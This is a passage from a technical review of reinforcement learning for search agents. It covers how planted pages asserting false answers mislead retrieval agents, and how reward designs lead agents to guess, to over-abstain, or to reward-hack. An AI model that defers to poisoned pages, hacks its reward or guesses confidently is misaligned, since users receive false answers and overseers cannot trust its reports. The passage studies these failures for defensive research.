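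### The case for learning judgment from answers

Search-R1 learned to search without examples of good searches, so an agent might also learn to judge sources without labels for credibility. The argument needs three premises:

1. The training data vary enough that no fixed habit earns as much as judging each document.
2. The documents carry signs of reliability that the model can read and that also apply to new documents.
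3. The model sometimes makes the right choice while exploring, so that training has a success to reinforce.

If all three hold, attempts that respond to signs of reliability will earn more on average than attempts that ignore them, so training will make the model respond to those signs more often. The calculation supports this. When 40% of documents are right, the possible gain of 0.24 is large, and even a judge slightly better than chance would do better than either fixed habit.

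But the calculation also shows that the training data must vary in particular ways. *KARL* reports that training on several kinds of search task made its agent generalise substantially better, but a wide range of tasks doesn't necessarily include a mix of true and false documents. The data would have to contain enough false documents for judging documents to increase the reward, true documents that correct a confident but mistaken memory, and unfamiliar questions with both true and false pages. Otherwise the agent could do as well by relying on its own confidence.

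ZeroSearch comes closer, because it controls the quality of the documents. A fine-tuned language model replaces the search engine during training and writes five short documents for each query, either "useful" or "noisy" ones. The chance of noisy documents rises as training proceeds:

pᵢ = p_start + (4^(i/m) − 1) / 3 × (p_end − p_start)

Here i is the current step and m is the total number of steps. Halfway through, 4^(1/2) = 2, so the probability has risen by only a third of its range. Sun and colleagues compared this schedule with a constant 50% chance of noise and tested both agents on real Google results. The rising schedule did better with both models, scoring 34.5% against 32.6% with Qwen2.5-3B and 36.1% against 34.8% with Llama-3.2-3B.

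Neither schedule was compared with training on useful documents alone, so it is unclear how much the noise itself helps. More importantly, the fine-tuning examples counted as noisy if they lacked enough information to answer the query. That mostly teaches an agent to cope with unhelpful passages, which it can recognise by checking whether they support an answer. The same setup could generate plausible false documents in known proportions, which would provide the kind of variety the argument depends on.

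The calculation assumes a chooser that knows which source is right, so it can't show whether a model would have any readable signs to use. If true and false pages look alike and the model can't tell when its memory is reliable, training can't make it more accurate than always trusting the source that is right more often overall. If signs do exist, training rewards the use of any that predict the answer key, including accidental traces of the falsification.

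Models that already defer strongly to documents may not explore other answers during training. If a model follows a lone false document 98% of the time, roughly the rate that Jeripity Venkata found in recent commercial models, all eight attempts in a GRPO group will follow it 85% of the time, and the model then learns nothing from the question. Knowledgeable-R1 addresses this by also sampling answers without the documents, so that the model can learn from correct answers it gives from memory.

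None of the three premises covers questions that the model can't answer correctly. A model might still check on these questions out of a habit it learned where checking increases the reward, but the reward wouldn't train it to check on them.

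## Ignoring the retrieved text

A model can earn an outcome reward by answering from memory, whatever its documents contain. A model that always does this ignores the retrieved text, so it gives the same answer with true documents, false ones or none. On the Hearst question, it answers 1887 whether it has read the planted pages or the true article. If it misremembers the year as 1885, it answers 1885 in both cases.

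Two other behaviours can look like ignoring the retrieved text in a log. An agent that skips the search also answers from memory, but it has no text to ignore. A model that rejects a bad document for a good reason may also answer from memory, but it would have followed a better document. A single trajectory can't distinguish this rejection from ignoring the text, so a test has to keep the question fixed and change the documents. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) describes such a test, in which each question appears once with all the passages it needs and once with an irrelevant passage replacing a necessary one.

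### Rewards for recalled answers

Ordinary training often accidentally rewards models for answering from memory. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, checked the 2018 copy of Wikipedia that most search agents train on. Of their 9,000 training questions, 3,321 needed articles missing from that copy. An agent trained with Search-R1's method still answered 1,697 of these correctly at least once. On 831 of them, every attempt succeeded, so GRPO had no differences in reward to learn from. The other 866, almost a tenth of the training set, did change the model, and most of those updates probably rewarded memory or luck rather than searching.

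When the researchers added the missing articles to the index, agents trained by four methods improved by 2 to 6 points. The gain can't be attributed entirely to fewer rewards for answering from memory, because the fuller index also meant that searching could succeed on more questions.

### Skipped and wasted searches

In *Beyond Outcome Reward*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied how agents search after training on exact match alone. They looked for three faults: answering without a search, repeating an identical query, and sending an invalid query, such as a blank one. With Qwen2.5-3B, 23.4% of attempts on the usual seven question sets had at least one.

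The retrieved text contained the correct answer in 43.2% of the faulty attempts and 64.5% of the others. Some of that gap arises because an agent that doesn't search can't retrieve anything. Hard questions may also cause both repeated queries and failed searches. The faults explain only a minority of the failures, since they occurred in 33.3% of the attempts that never retrieved the answer with the 3B model and 19.6% with the 7B model.

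Wang and colleagues' remedy, DeSA, trains the agent in two stages. The first gives a reward of 1 if a reference answer appears anywhere in the retrieved text, and the second uses exact match. For the 3B model the results were:

| Training | Attempts with a fault | Answer in retrieved text | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match only | 23.4% | 59.5% | 36.0% |
| DeSA, first stage | 14.6% | 62.6% | 29.2% |
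| DeSA, both stages | 7.0% | 64.5% | 40.3% |

Rewarding retrieval first clearly helped, but reducing search faults was not enough by itself. Deducting 0.2 for faults during the first stage cut them to 5.1%, but the final average across the seven sets was lower with the deduction (34.7%) than without it (36.3%). The first stage also has to end early. After about 50 steps, exact match fell abruptly while retrieval kept improving, because the agent could earn the retrieval reward without answering well.

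DeSA makes the agent more likely to retrieve the evidence, but neither reward depends on whether the agent uses it. An agent that finds Hearst's biography, ignores it and answers 1887 from memory earns full reward in both stages.

### Penalties for unneeded searches

Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAAS*, report nearly the opposite problem, unnecessary searching. When trained with an outcome reward, their agent almost always searched before answering by step 50. By the end of training, about half of its searches came after it already had enough evidence. They therefore treat a search as a fault if the agent could have answered from memory, whereas Wang and colleagues fault the agent for skipping the search.

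A fixed charge for every search made their agent avoid necessary searches too, and training collapsed at around step 250. *Eliciting Self-Verification in Multimodal Reasoning Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same warning about uniform penalties. SAAS instead has the model attempt each training question both with and without search, and sets the penalty by comparing the results:

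- If at least two attempts without search are correct, every search costs something.
- If no attempt without search is correct but some with search are, only the searches beyond the smallest number that any successful attempt needed cost something.
- In all other cases searching is free.

The penalty applies only to fully correct answers, and only after accuracy has stopped improving under the ordinary reward. With Qwen2.5-7B, SAAS averaged 0.97 searches per question and 48.7% accuracy, as judged by GPT-4, compared with 1.25 searches and 42.9% accuracy for Search-R1.

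Such a penalty also discourages checking. If the agent usually remembers 1887, it gets less reward for looking up Hearst to confirm the date than for answering immediately. If it doesn't remember, it gets less reward for opening a second page to corroborate the first than for stopping. The rule that sets the penalty uses the answer key, which the agent won't have after training, so the agent can only learn to skip the check when it is confident. Skipping the check is sensible for stable facts, and skipping a search also avoids planted pages. It is risky for facts that have changed since training, because the agent can be just as confident in an outdated memory.

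The penalty might do less harm in an index with planted pages, since stopping early would often lead to a wrong answer and lose the whole reward. Tang and colleagues used ordinary Wikipedia text, so their results don't show how much the penalty reduces checking.

### What large agents do with their evidence

Larger agents seem to draw on memory more when they search than when they answer. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested recent models such as Kimi-K2.5 and GLM-5.1 on hard browsing questions. In more than half of the queries, the key information had first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in a retrieved page. When a search returned a supporting document, the evidence appeared in the agent's reasoning or answer within the next three rounds at most 32.2% of the time.

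The researchers call this dependence on intrinsic knowledge, but another of their results doesn't fit the idea that the agents ignore documents. Without any tools, six models answered an average of 26.1% of questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. The average fell to 6.2% when the models could search an index with all supporting documents removed. If they had ignored the documents, it would have stayed near 26.1%. The models lost answers they could have recalled, perhaps because unhelpful pages misled them or because they wouldn't give an answer they couldn't confirm.

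*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) supports the same conclusion. On 366 questions, agents that found the key document answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with only 2.2% for those that didn't. Memory alone can't account for much of the agents' success on questions like these.

### How Knowledgeable-R1 rewards memory

If agents give up correct memories too easily, training could teach them to hold on. Lin, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement*, propose Knowledgeable-R1 for this purpose. For each training question:

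1. The model writes a group of answers without documents.
2. It writes another group with the documents in its prompt.
3. A program takes the answers from the first group and computes how probable each of their tokens would be if the documents were in the prompt. The model writes nothing new here.

The third step lets training make a remembered answer more probable in the presence of a document that contradicts it. Exact match supplies all the rewards. Each answer's advantage comes from comparing its reward with others, using the GRPO formula:

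| Answer | Local advantage: compared with | Global advantage: compared with |
|---|---|---|
| From memory, no documents in the prompt | Other memory answers | – |
| Written with documents | Other answers written with documents | The pool |
| From memory, re-scored with documents in the prompt | – | The pool |

The pool contains the answers written with documents and the re-scored memory answers. Answers written with documents receive the sum of both advantages, which somewhat favors the documents. When a re-scored memory answer has a negative advantage, the program multiplies that advantage by a number β between 0.01 and 1 to soften the penalty.

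Suppose the model answers the Hearst question four times from memory, giving 1887 three times and 1895 once. It then answers four times with the planted pages, giving 1890 each time. Under ordinary GRPO, the last four answers all earn 0, so the model learns nothing from them. The pool of all eight answers contains three rewards of 1 and five of 0, so its mean is 0.375 and its standard deviation is 0.484. With the planted pages in the prompt, each 1887 answer gets an advantage of +1.29 and each 1890 answer gets −0.77. The 1895 answer also gets −0.77, which shrinks to −0.008 if β is 0.01.

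If the documents are right and memory is wrong in all four attempts, each document answer gets +1 from the pool and each memory answer gets −1 before softening. The model still learns to follow a true document, but a low β does little to discourage it from repeating a wrong memory.

Training adjusts β with this rule:

β = (D − M₊) / M₋, limited to the range 0.01 to 1

D is the total advantage of the document answers in a batch, and M₊ and M₋ are the totals of the positive and negative advantages among re-scored memory answers. Advantages within a complete group or pool sum to zero, so D equals −(M₊ + M₋), and the rule simplifies to β = 2M₊/|M₋| − 1. The penalty is therefore softest when the negative total is about twice the positive total or more in magnitude, which happens when document answers have been doing considerably better than memory answers.

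In one run, β fell from 0.23 to 0.01 within eight steps. Going by Lin and colleagues' own rule, this probably happened simply because the documents did better on average than the model's memory. Half the training documents were right, while the untrained model's memory was right about a quarter of the time. Lin and colleagues instead take the fall as a sign that the training quickly detects unreliable context.

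### Results with misleading documents

The main tests use ConFiQA, which *Context-DPO* (2024) introduced for the opposite purpose, to measure whether models follow a passage even when it contradicts real-world knowledge. Its false contexts come from replacing one entity in a fact with another, such as the name of a country's head of state, and generating text around the altered fact. Lin and colleagues kept the true answer as the correct one. For Qwen2.5-7B with false contexts, the exact-match scores were:

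| Model | One-step questions | Multi-step, one false fact | Multi-step, several false facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, without documents | 32.3% | 25.9% | 25.8% |
| Untrained, with documents | 11.3% | 13.5% | 8.1% |
| GRPO, with documents | 26.0% | 26.9% | 19.7% |
| Knowledgeable-R1, with documents | 29.4% | 43.9% | 37.3% |

Knowledgeable-R1 does far better than ordinary GRPO on the multi-step questions. But on the set with several false facts, an untrained model that never sees the documents also beats GRPO, by 25.8% to 19.7%. On one-step questions, the untrained model beats Knowledgeable-R1 too. Resisting false documents is therefore not enough to show good judgment, since hiding the documents gives much of the same benefit. This comparison depends on the model, though. With Llama-3.1-8B, GRPO beat the untrained model without documents on both multi-step sets.

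Repeating the false claim had little effect on Knowledgeable-R1, whose accuracy fell from 43.9% to 40.1% as the number of misleading passages rose from one to eight. The model could have rejected the claim because it remembered the truth, or discounted the extra passages because it recognised them as copies.

### Whether it still uses the documents

The trained model's own score without documents is the most direct test of ignoring. For multi-step questions with one false fact, Lin and colleagues report scores on two test sets, one with true documents and one with false:

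| Model | True set, documents hidden | True set, documents shown | False set, documents hidden | False set, documents shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.7% | 65.7% | 25.9% | 13.5% |
| GRPO | 32.5% | 77.6% | 31.5% | 26.9% |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 35.6% | 75.1% | 36.7% | 43.9% |

True documents raised Knowledgeable-R1's score by 39.5 points, so it does not ignore them. Much of its apparent resistance to false documents comes from better recall, since training raised its score without documents from 25.9% to 36.7%. Even false documents raised its score by another 7.2 points. Each of these contexts surrounds one false fact with accurate text, so the model probably used the accurate parts, though the passages may also have helped it recall the answers.

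Lin and colleagues argue from such results that their method preserves the model's use of context. With Qwen2.5-7B and true documents, Knowledgeable-R1 scored 2.5 and 1.9 points below ordinary GRPO on the two multi-step sets and 0.9 points above it on one-step questions. They also show that doubling the weight on answers written with documents can reverse the loss on the set with several facts, where accuracy with true documents rose from 75.5% to 78.0%, slightly above GRPO's 77.4%. Accuracy with false documents fell from 37.3% to 32.7%, still well above GRPO's 19.7%.

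The case for Knowledgeable-R1 is weaker for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B. On the same set, its accuracy on true documents was 59.8% with Knowledgeable-R1 and 70.6% with GRPO. At the default weights, Knowledgeable-R1 is more accurate than GRPO for the 7B model if more than about 10% of documents are false, but for the 3B model only if more than about 44% are. For the 14B model on this set, Knowledgeable-R1 led by only 0.5 points with true documents and 1.3 with false ones.

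### Whether it learned when to trust

Lin and colleagues conclude that the model learns when to rely on its memory and when on the context. However, the training compares answers only by whether they are correct, without any check of the documents. The model could therefore learn to follow the documents unless its memory is strong, without examining them.

Splitting the scores by which source is right gives a closer view. These figures are for Qwen2.5-7B on the set with several false facts, and "memory" means the untrained model's answer without documents:

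| Memory | Documents | GRPO | Knowledgeable-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | True | 93.2% | 95.2% |
| Right | False | 46.5% | 79.6% |
| Wrong | True | 72.2% | 69.1% |
| Wrong | False | 10.4% | 22.6% |

The second row shows a large gain in keeping correct memories, and the third shows that this lowered the score by only about three points when documents correct the model. A model that always put memory first could not score 69.1% there. But "wrong" covers both confident mistakes and guesses, and only confident mistakes test whether a true document can overturn a confident memory. If most of the wrong answers were guesses, a model that follows the documents whenever it is unsure would do well in this row. As with the perfect chooser in the reward calculation, a good score can reflect knowledge of the model's own reliability rather than the document's.

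Almost three quarters of the questions with false documents fall into the last row. This row contributes about 9.1 of the 17.6 points by which Knowledgeable-R1 beats GRPO with false documents, and the second row contributes about 8.6. More than half of the gain therefore comes from questions that the untrained model couldn't answer from memory. Better recall, use of the accurate text around the false facts, or both could explain the improvement on these questions. For the 77.4% that the model still got wrong, exact match can't show whether it believed the false passage or doubted it and guessed.

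Knowledgeable-R1's advantage on this set depends on hardly penalising wrong answers from memory. Averaged over true and false documents, it scored 48.1% when those answers received the full penalty, about the same as GRPO's 48.6%. It scored 56.0% with β fixed at 0.01 and 56.4% with the adjustable β. The light penalty deliberately biases the model towards memory, and the separate reward for following true documents limits that bias.

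The mix of training documents also had a large effect. For multi-step questions with one false fact, the scores with false documents were:

| False documents in training | GRPO | Knowledgeable-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 26.9% | 43.9% |
| 25% | 20.0% | 29.3% |
| 1% | 14.3% | 17.3% |

Lin and colleagues cite the last row as evidence of "a genuine decision boundary", because the model still beats GRPO after seeing very few false documents. But 17.3% is below the 25.9% that the untrained model scores without documents, so most of the resistance has gone. Some decline is reasonable, since a careful reader should trust documents more when they are rarely wrong. But if the model could recognize clear signs of falsehood, its resistance should depend less on the share of false documents in training. As in the reward calculation, the incentive to learn such signs also nearly disappears when false documents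 are this rare.

### A choice between true and false passages

The best hint that trained models can judge which passages are true comes from a test in which the prompt contains both true and false ones. Qwen2.5-7B scored 75.3% when trained with GRPO and 76.3% with Knowledgeable-R1, although the untrained model could answer only 29.7% of the questions from memory. Lin and colleagues also report scores on those questions alone, which imply that both methods scored about 68% on the rest. With only true documents in the prompt, the two methods scored between 69% and 73% on questions the model couldn't recall. Picking between true and false passages at random would have produced only about half that score.

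Both models therefore seem to prefer the true passage even when they can't produce the answer. They may find it easier to recognise a correct name than to recall it. Replacing an entity can also make a passage implausible and so easier to reject, as Sun and colleagues found. Less usefully, the models may be detecting traces of the alteration, as with RbFT. If the true passages come first or outnumber the false ones, the models could also pick them out by position or by counting.

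The GRPO-trained model reached this score without handling memory specially, but it answered correctly only 46.5% of the time when all the documents were false and the model had known the answer before training. Preferring a true passage to a false one is evidently easier than rejecting a false passage when there is no true one to compare it with. A test that mixed true passages with an equal number containing errors written by people, in random order, would help show whether the preference depends on the content or on traces of how the researchers made the original test.

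## Accepting the first stated answer, and guessing when evidence is missing

An agent can earn an outcome reward by accepting the first answer it finds in the retrieved documents, as well as by ignoring them. On the Hearst question, such an agent stops searching at the first page that states an answer, so it answers 1890 if a planted page comes up first and 1887 if the true article does.

Accepting the first stated answer, like believing every document, reduces reward only slightly when the index contains ordinary Wikipedia text. An agent that keeps checking can even lose reward if it runs out of searches or switches to a worse answer from a later page.

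### Planted pages that repeat a false answer

Yang and colleagues measured this habit in the experiment that produced the Hearst example. They kept Search-R1's index and search limits, and used 1,114 questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, each with a known passage that states the answer. They had a language model write short pages that asserted a false answer without supporting detail, then added one, three or eight of these pages to the index and left the true passage in place.

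Deference is the share of questions on which an agent switches to the planted answer, counting only questions it answers correctly with the unaltered index. Search-R1 deferred on 48% of these questions with one planted page and 66% with eight, four to five points more than the 7-billion-parameter model it was trained from. Larger models did no better. With eight planted pages, untrained Qwen2.5 deferred on 61% of questions at 7 billion parameters and 63% at 32 billion.

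The gap between Search-R1 and its base model is weak evidence that reward training makes the habit worse. It rests on about 300 questions for Search-R1 and 200 for the base model, so sampling error alone could produce it. The researchers also trained three models themselves with an exact-match reward:

| Model | One planted page, untrained | One planted page, trained | Eight planted pages, untrained | Eight planted pages, trained |
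|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.7% | 42.7% | 62.5% | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.9% | 35.2% | 58.8% | 67.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.3% | 33.8% | 70.0% | 66.7% |

Training increased deference to eight pages in both Qwen models but not in Llama, and it reduced deference to a single page in two of the three models. The models evidently deferred to pages before training, and an exact-match reward did little to stop this.

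The researchers also planted pages with the true answer, worded like the false ones. Eight true pages raised accuracy from 17–26% to 48–57%, depending on the model, while eight false ones lowered it to 5–9%. Search-R1 averaged 2.49 searches per question with the unaltered index and about 1.9 with either set of planted pages. It therefore stops searching when a page states an answer, whether or not the answer is true.

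### Stopping before the true passage

Agents that found the true passage mostly kept their correct answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, the results on the same questions were:

| Training | Planted pages | Attempts that reached the true passage | Deference when they did | Deference when they didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 52.6% | 39.2% | 52.2% |
| None | 8 | 20.1% | 30.8% | 69.7% |
| Exact match | 1 | 72.0% | 27.0% | 56.8% |
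| Exact match | 8 | 31.2% | 33.7% | 81.9% |

With more planted pages, agents reached the true passage much less often, because the planted pages filled the top search results and the agents stopped early. Once an agent had the true passage, eight planted pages misled it about as often as one. If the exact-match agent always reached the true passage and still deferred on 33.7% of questions, its overall deference with eight pages would fall from about 67% to 34%, so stopping early could account for roughly half of its deference.

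That estimate is probably too generous, because the attempts that reached the passage may have been on easier questions. Yang and colleagues also made Search-R1 search at least three times and hid passages it had already seen. With eight planted pages, the share of attempts that reached the true passage rose from 14.0% to 29.5%, but accuracy rose only from 7.3% to 11.0%, and deference was still 55.5%.

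Extra searches help little if the agent uses them to confirm the answer it already has. For example, Search-R1 was asked who wrote the song sung by the performer of *The Story*. It found planted pages that named Tim Hanseroth, then searched for that name and found that he writes songs for the singer Brandi Carlile. It gave his name instead of the correct answer, Phil Hanseroth.

### Why exact match discourages abstention

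When no retrieved passage contains the answer, an agent can keep searching, abstain or guess. Exact match encourages guessing, because a wrong answer scores no lower than an abstention.

Because of this difference, GRPO trains the model to abstain less. Suppose in a group of eight attempts, two are right, three are wrong and three abstain. The right answers each get an advantage of +1.73, and the other six attempts each get −0.58. The five attempts that gave an answer have a combined advantage of +1.73, while the three abstentions have −1.73. The update therefore makes answering more likely, even though most of the answers were wrong.

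To test the effect, Yang and colleagues removed the passages that state the answer and searched repeatedly to check that no copy remained. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with Search-R1's method and a prompt that allowed it to abstain. Within 100 training steps, its abstention rate on held-out questions with removed evidence fell from 47% to between 3% and 14%, depending on the random seed.

Much of what the model lost was a general willingness to abstain. Every model the researchers tested abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was deleted than when it was intact, so the original 47% did not reflect a reliable ability to tell when evidence was missing. The published Search-R1 model still abstained on 36.6% of the deleted-evidence questions when a new prompt allowed it to. Its training prompt did not offer that option, so there were probably few abstentions for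 training to discourage.

The same loss occurs without retrieval. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. On word problems that lack a solution, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards. One altered problem leaves out the starting number of a sequence, so many answers are possible. A model with ordinary training assumed that the sequence had 18 numbers and answered 37.

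To fix this, they made 10% of the training problems unanswerable and rewarded "I don't know" only on those problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate rose from 8% to 85% on the unsolvable word problems and from 9% to 99% on unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. Accuracy on solvable problems fell by two to seven points on four of five test sets and stayed the same on the fifth.

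Shi and colleagues take the factual result as a sign that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. But they tested no answerable factual questions, so the models may instead have become more willing to refuse any question outside mathematics. The smallest model hardly changed until at least 30% of its training problems were unanswerable.

### A penalty for wrong answers

Another remedy is to make a wrong answer cost more than an abstention. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected reward is:

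p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−λ) = p(1 + λ) − λ

This is greater than 0, the reward for abstaining, only when p > λ/(1 + λ).

| Penalty λ | Answering pays if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 (exact match) | 0% |
| 0.1 | 9.1% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 90% |

With λ = 0.1, an agent that is 20% sure of its answer should give it, because the expected reward is 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.12. With λ = 1, the expected reward is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so the agent should abstain. The formula is a form of Chow's rule, from a 1970 paper on when a recognition system should decline to classify an input.

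Unlike exact match, the penalty also makes rejecting a false page score higher than repeating it when the agent has no other source for the answer, since a false answer scores −λ and declining to answer scores 0.

### How GRPO can cancel the penalty

The division by the group's standard deviation in standard GRPO can remove λ. Yang and colleagues prove it for groups without a right answer. If k of G attempts abstain and the rest are wrong, then:

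mean = −λ(G − k)/G

standard deviation = λ√(k(G − k))/G

An abstention is λ(G − k)/G above the mean, so dividing by the standard deviation gives it an advantage of √((G − k)/k). A wrong answer gets −√(k/(G − k)). Neither expression contains λ. With two abstentions and six wrong answers:

| Penalty λ | Abstention, no division | Wrong answer, no division | Abstention, with division | Wrong answer, with division |
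|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.075 | −0.025 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1 | +0.75 | −0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |

In a group of two attempts, one that answers and one that abstains, the attempt with the higher reward always gets +1 after the division and the other gets −1. Training then favours answering only if answers are right more than half the time, whatever the penalty, even though the threshold should be 9.1% when λ = 0.1. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, note that in general the shift in the threshold depends on the group's size and on how success rates vary across questions.

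With the division and λ = 0.1, Yang and colleagues' agent was abstaining on 61% to 79% of answerable questions within 50 steps. They fixed this by subtracting the group mean without dividing.

### Whether training follows the rule

Even without the division, a trained model may not apply the threshold question by question. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on grade-school mathematics, without retrieval. Before training, 70.1% of the model's answers were right, so they predicted that it would switch from answering to abstaining at a penalty of 0.701/0.299 = 2.34. After 100 steps, the results on held-out problems were:

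| Penalty λ | Chance of being right needed to answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.9 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.9 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.4 | 90% | At least 99% (two runs) |

Under the largest penalty, the model abstained even on problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. Under the smaller penalties, it answered most problems where its success rate had been too low to justify answering. The updates seem to have made the model more likely to answer or abstain in general, with its choice depending only to a limited extent on the individual problem.

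The run with λ = 2.9 kept answering, although its penalty was above the predicted switching point, because its accuracy on the questions it answered rose quickly, passing the required 75% within 40 steps. Bottman and Oblomkov describe this as a race between improvement and the disappearance of answers from the training samples. Under the largest penalty, accuracy reached only 77% to 80% before the answers disappeared. In a separate logic task, they found that training with a generous reward before tightening it kept models from collapsing, but they did not test that schedule on abstention.

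### An abstention reward for each question

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, give the agent a positive reward for abstaining and set its size separately for each training question. Their method, AWA-RL, first measures how often an agent trained without abstention answers the question correctly. If that share is p, the starting reward for abstaining is:

1 − pᵞ

Values of p below 0.05 are set to 0.05 before the calculation. The exponent γ, which the researchers call the "courage" factor, lies between 0 and 1, and smaller values encourage answering. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0.

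With γ = 0.2, the abstention reward is only 0.02 for a question the earlier agent answered correctly 90% of the time, and 0.45 for one it answered correctly 5% of the time. Answering and abstaining have the same expected reward when p is about 0.245. During training, the method also lowers the abstention reward if the agent abstains more often than expected and raises it if it abstains too little.

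A fixed reward for abstaining worked badly. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct began reinforcement learning without supervised examples, a reward of just 0.05 made it abstain 99.9% of the time, which Zhang and colleagues call reward hacking. Their training rescales rewards by the standard deviation within each group, which probably contributed. In a group without a right answer, this gives a reward of 0.05 the same effect as one of 0.5.

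Adding unanswerable questions, as Shi and colleagues did in mathematics, was also unreliable. When 30% of the questions were unanswerable, an agent without supervised examples abstained 52.2% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 47.2% to 30.5%. An agent that had first imitated 5,000 trajectories from a stronger model abstained only 1.8% of the time.

AWA-RL did better when it followed the same supervised stage. On three sets of multi-step questions, the averages with γ = 0.2 were:

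| Reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing for abstaining | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
| Fixed reward of 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% | 64.9% |
| AWA-RL | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% |

Compared with giving nothing for abstention, AWA-RL removed about 16 wrong answers per 100 questions at the cost of about two right ones.

In an independent test, Yang and colleagues found that the published AWA-RL model never abstained on questions with deleted evidence and deferred to eight planted pages 58.6% of the time. The test allowed four searches, while AWA-RL's training allowed 20 turns. On one of the two test sets, about 60% of the attempts with deleted evidence ended with the agent attempting a fifth search. But doubling the limit to eight raised abstention only to about 0.5%. On ordinary question sets, the model abstained at most about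 1% of the time, far below the 19.2% that Zhang and colleagues report, so the two set-ups must differ in some other important way.

### Training agents to search past planted pages

EchoSpec, Yang and colleagues' own method, changes the index during training as well as the reward. Each change has a known target answer:

| Change to the index | Target |
|---|---|
| Add reworded copies of the true passage | The original answer |
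| Plant pages with a false answer | The original answer |
| Plant pages with the true answer | The original answer |
| Edit the true passage to state a false answer | The false answer |
| Delete the true passage | Abstention |

In the first stage, the agent learns to imitate successful searches. A 32-billion-parameter model writes these searches with the help of a note that lists the articles leading to the answer. To guard against rationales that depend on the answer key, the researchers discard any trajectory that refers to the note or looks up an article before the question or an earlier passage has mentioned it. They then remove the note and train the agent, a smaller model, on 3,582 of these trajectories.

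The second stage is reinforcement learning without the division by the standard deviation. The agent earns 1 for the target answer if it has retrieved the true passage and 0.25 if it hasn't. It earns 1 for abstaining when the evidence is missing, 0 for abstaining otherwise, and −0.1 for anything else. It also gets a bonus for finding the relevant articles. The bonus doesn't depend on the answer, so it doesn't affect the choice between answering and abstaining.

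For Qwen2.5-7B, the results were:

| Training | Deference, one planted page | Deference, eight pages | Reached true passage, eight pages | Accuracy, eight pages | Abstention, evidence deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | 58.8% | 7.1% | 5.5% | 49.2% |
| Exact match | 35.2% | 67.7% | 15.9% | 8.1% | 1.4% |
| Penalty reward, no first stage | 45.4% | 69.4% | 9.4% | 5.2% | 32.5% |
| First stage only | 20.8% | 47.2% | 21.0% | 13.9% | 33.1% |
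| Both stages | 14.3% | 28.9% | 25.8% | 16.7% | 37.6% |
| Both stages, λ = 0 | 12.9% | 29.3% | 28.7% | 19.5% | 20.6% |

The penalty reward didn't reduce deference on its own because the untrained agent rarely searched past the planted pages, so the reward had little to reinforce. After the first stage taught the agent to search past them, the second stage reduced its rate of deference to eight planted pages from 47.2% to 28.9%.

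The last row shows that the penalty affects abstention but not deference. Removing it barely changed deference and slightly raised accuracy with planted pages. Even without the penalty, the agent abstained on 20.6% of the questions with deleted evidence, presumably because training still rewarded abstention there.

The first stage also depended heavily on the larger model. When the 7-billion-parameter model wrote its own guided examples, it deferred to eight pages 51.5% of the time after both stages.

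EchoSpec helped the agent use the true passage better as well as find it more often. Search-R1 reached the passage more often when forced to search three times (29.5%), but its accuracy was only 11.0%, compared with EchoSpec's 16.7%. When EchoSpec reached the passage, it deferred to eight planted pages on 5.6% of questions in one test set and 13.0% in the other.

The agent still fails often. Its accuracy was 16.7% with eight planted pages and 27.3% with the index unaltered, and in about three quarters of attempts it never reached the true passage. On seven ordinary question sets, it gave the right answer 34.9% of the time, below Search-R1's 38.4%, because it abstained more. When it answered, it was right 47.1% of the time.

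Low deference doesn't guarantee correct answers either. TrustRAG, a filter that removes clusters of suspiciously similar passages, reduced the untrained model's deference to 22.8%, lower than EchoSpec's. The model's accuracy with this filter was only 9.4%, because removing false pages doesn't supply the true one. Combining TrustRAG with EchoSpec gave 12.8% deference and 19.0% accuracy.

EchoSpec's targets also limit what the agent can learn about credibility. When the researchers edit the true passage to state a false answer, the agent is rewarded only if it repeats that answer. This teaches the agent to follow a full article over a bare claim, whether or not the article is true. A planted page that looked like an encyclopedia article and fitted the chain of searches might mislead it, though the researchers didn't test this.

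### Whether abstaining is a judgment of sources

An agent can abstain because no passage states an answer, because the question looks hard, or because the only passage that answers it seems unreliable. The first reason involves judging whether the evidence is sufficient, and only the last involves judging credibility. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the agent had to find how many miles of highways a city has. It worked out that the city was Nanjing and found a passage about its highways, but the figure was missing from the text, so it rightly abstained without having to doubt any source.

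A penalty makes an agent act on doubt it already has. If planted pages leave it 90% sure that Hearst entered publishing in 1890, it should give that answer whenever the penalty is below 9. A larger penalty might prevent the error, but it would also stop the agent from answering many questions it would get right. Repeated penalties could in principle teach the agent to be less sure after reading bare claims, but there is no sign of this in EchoSpec's results, where deference was about the same with and without the penalty.

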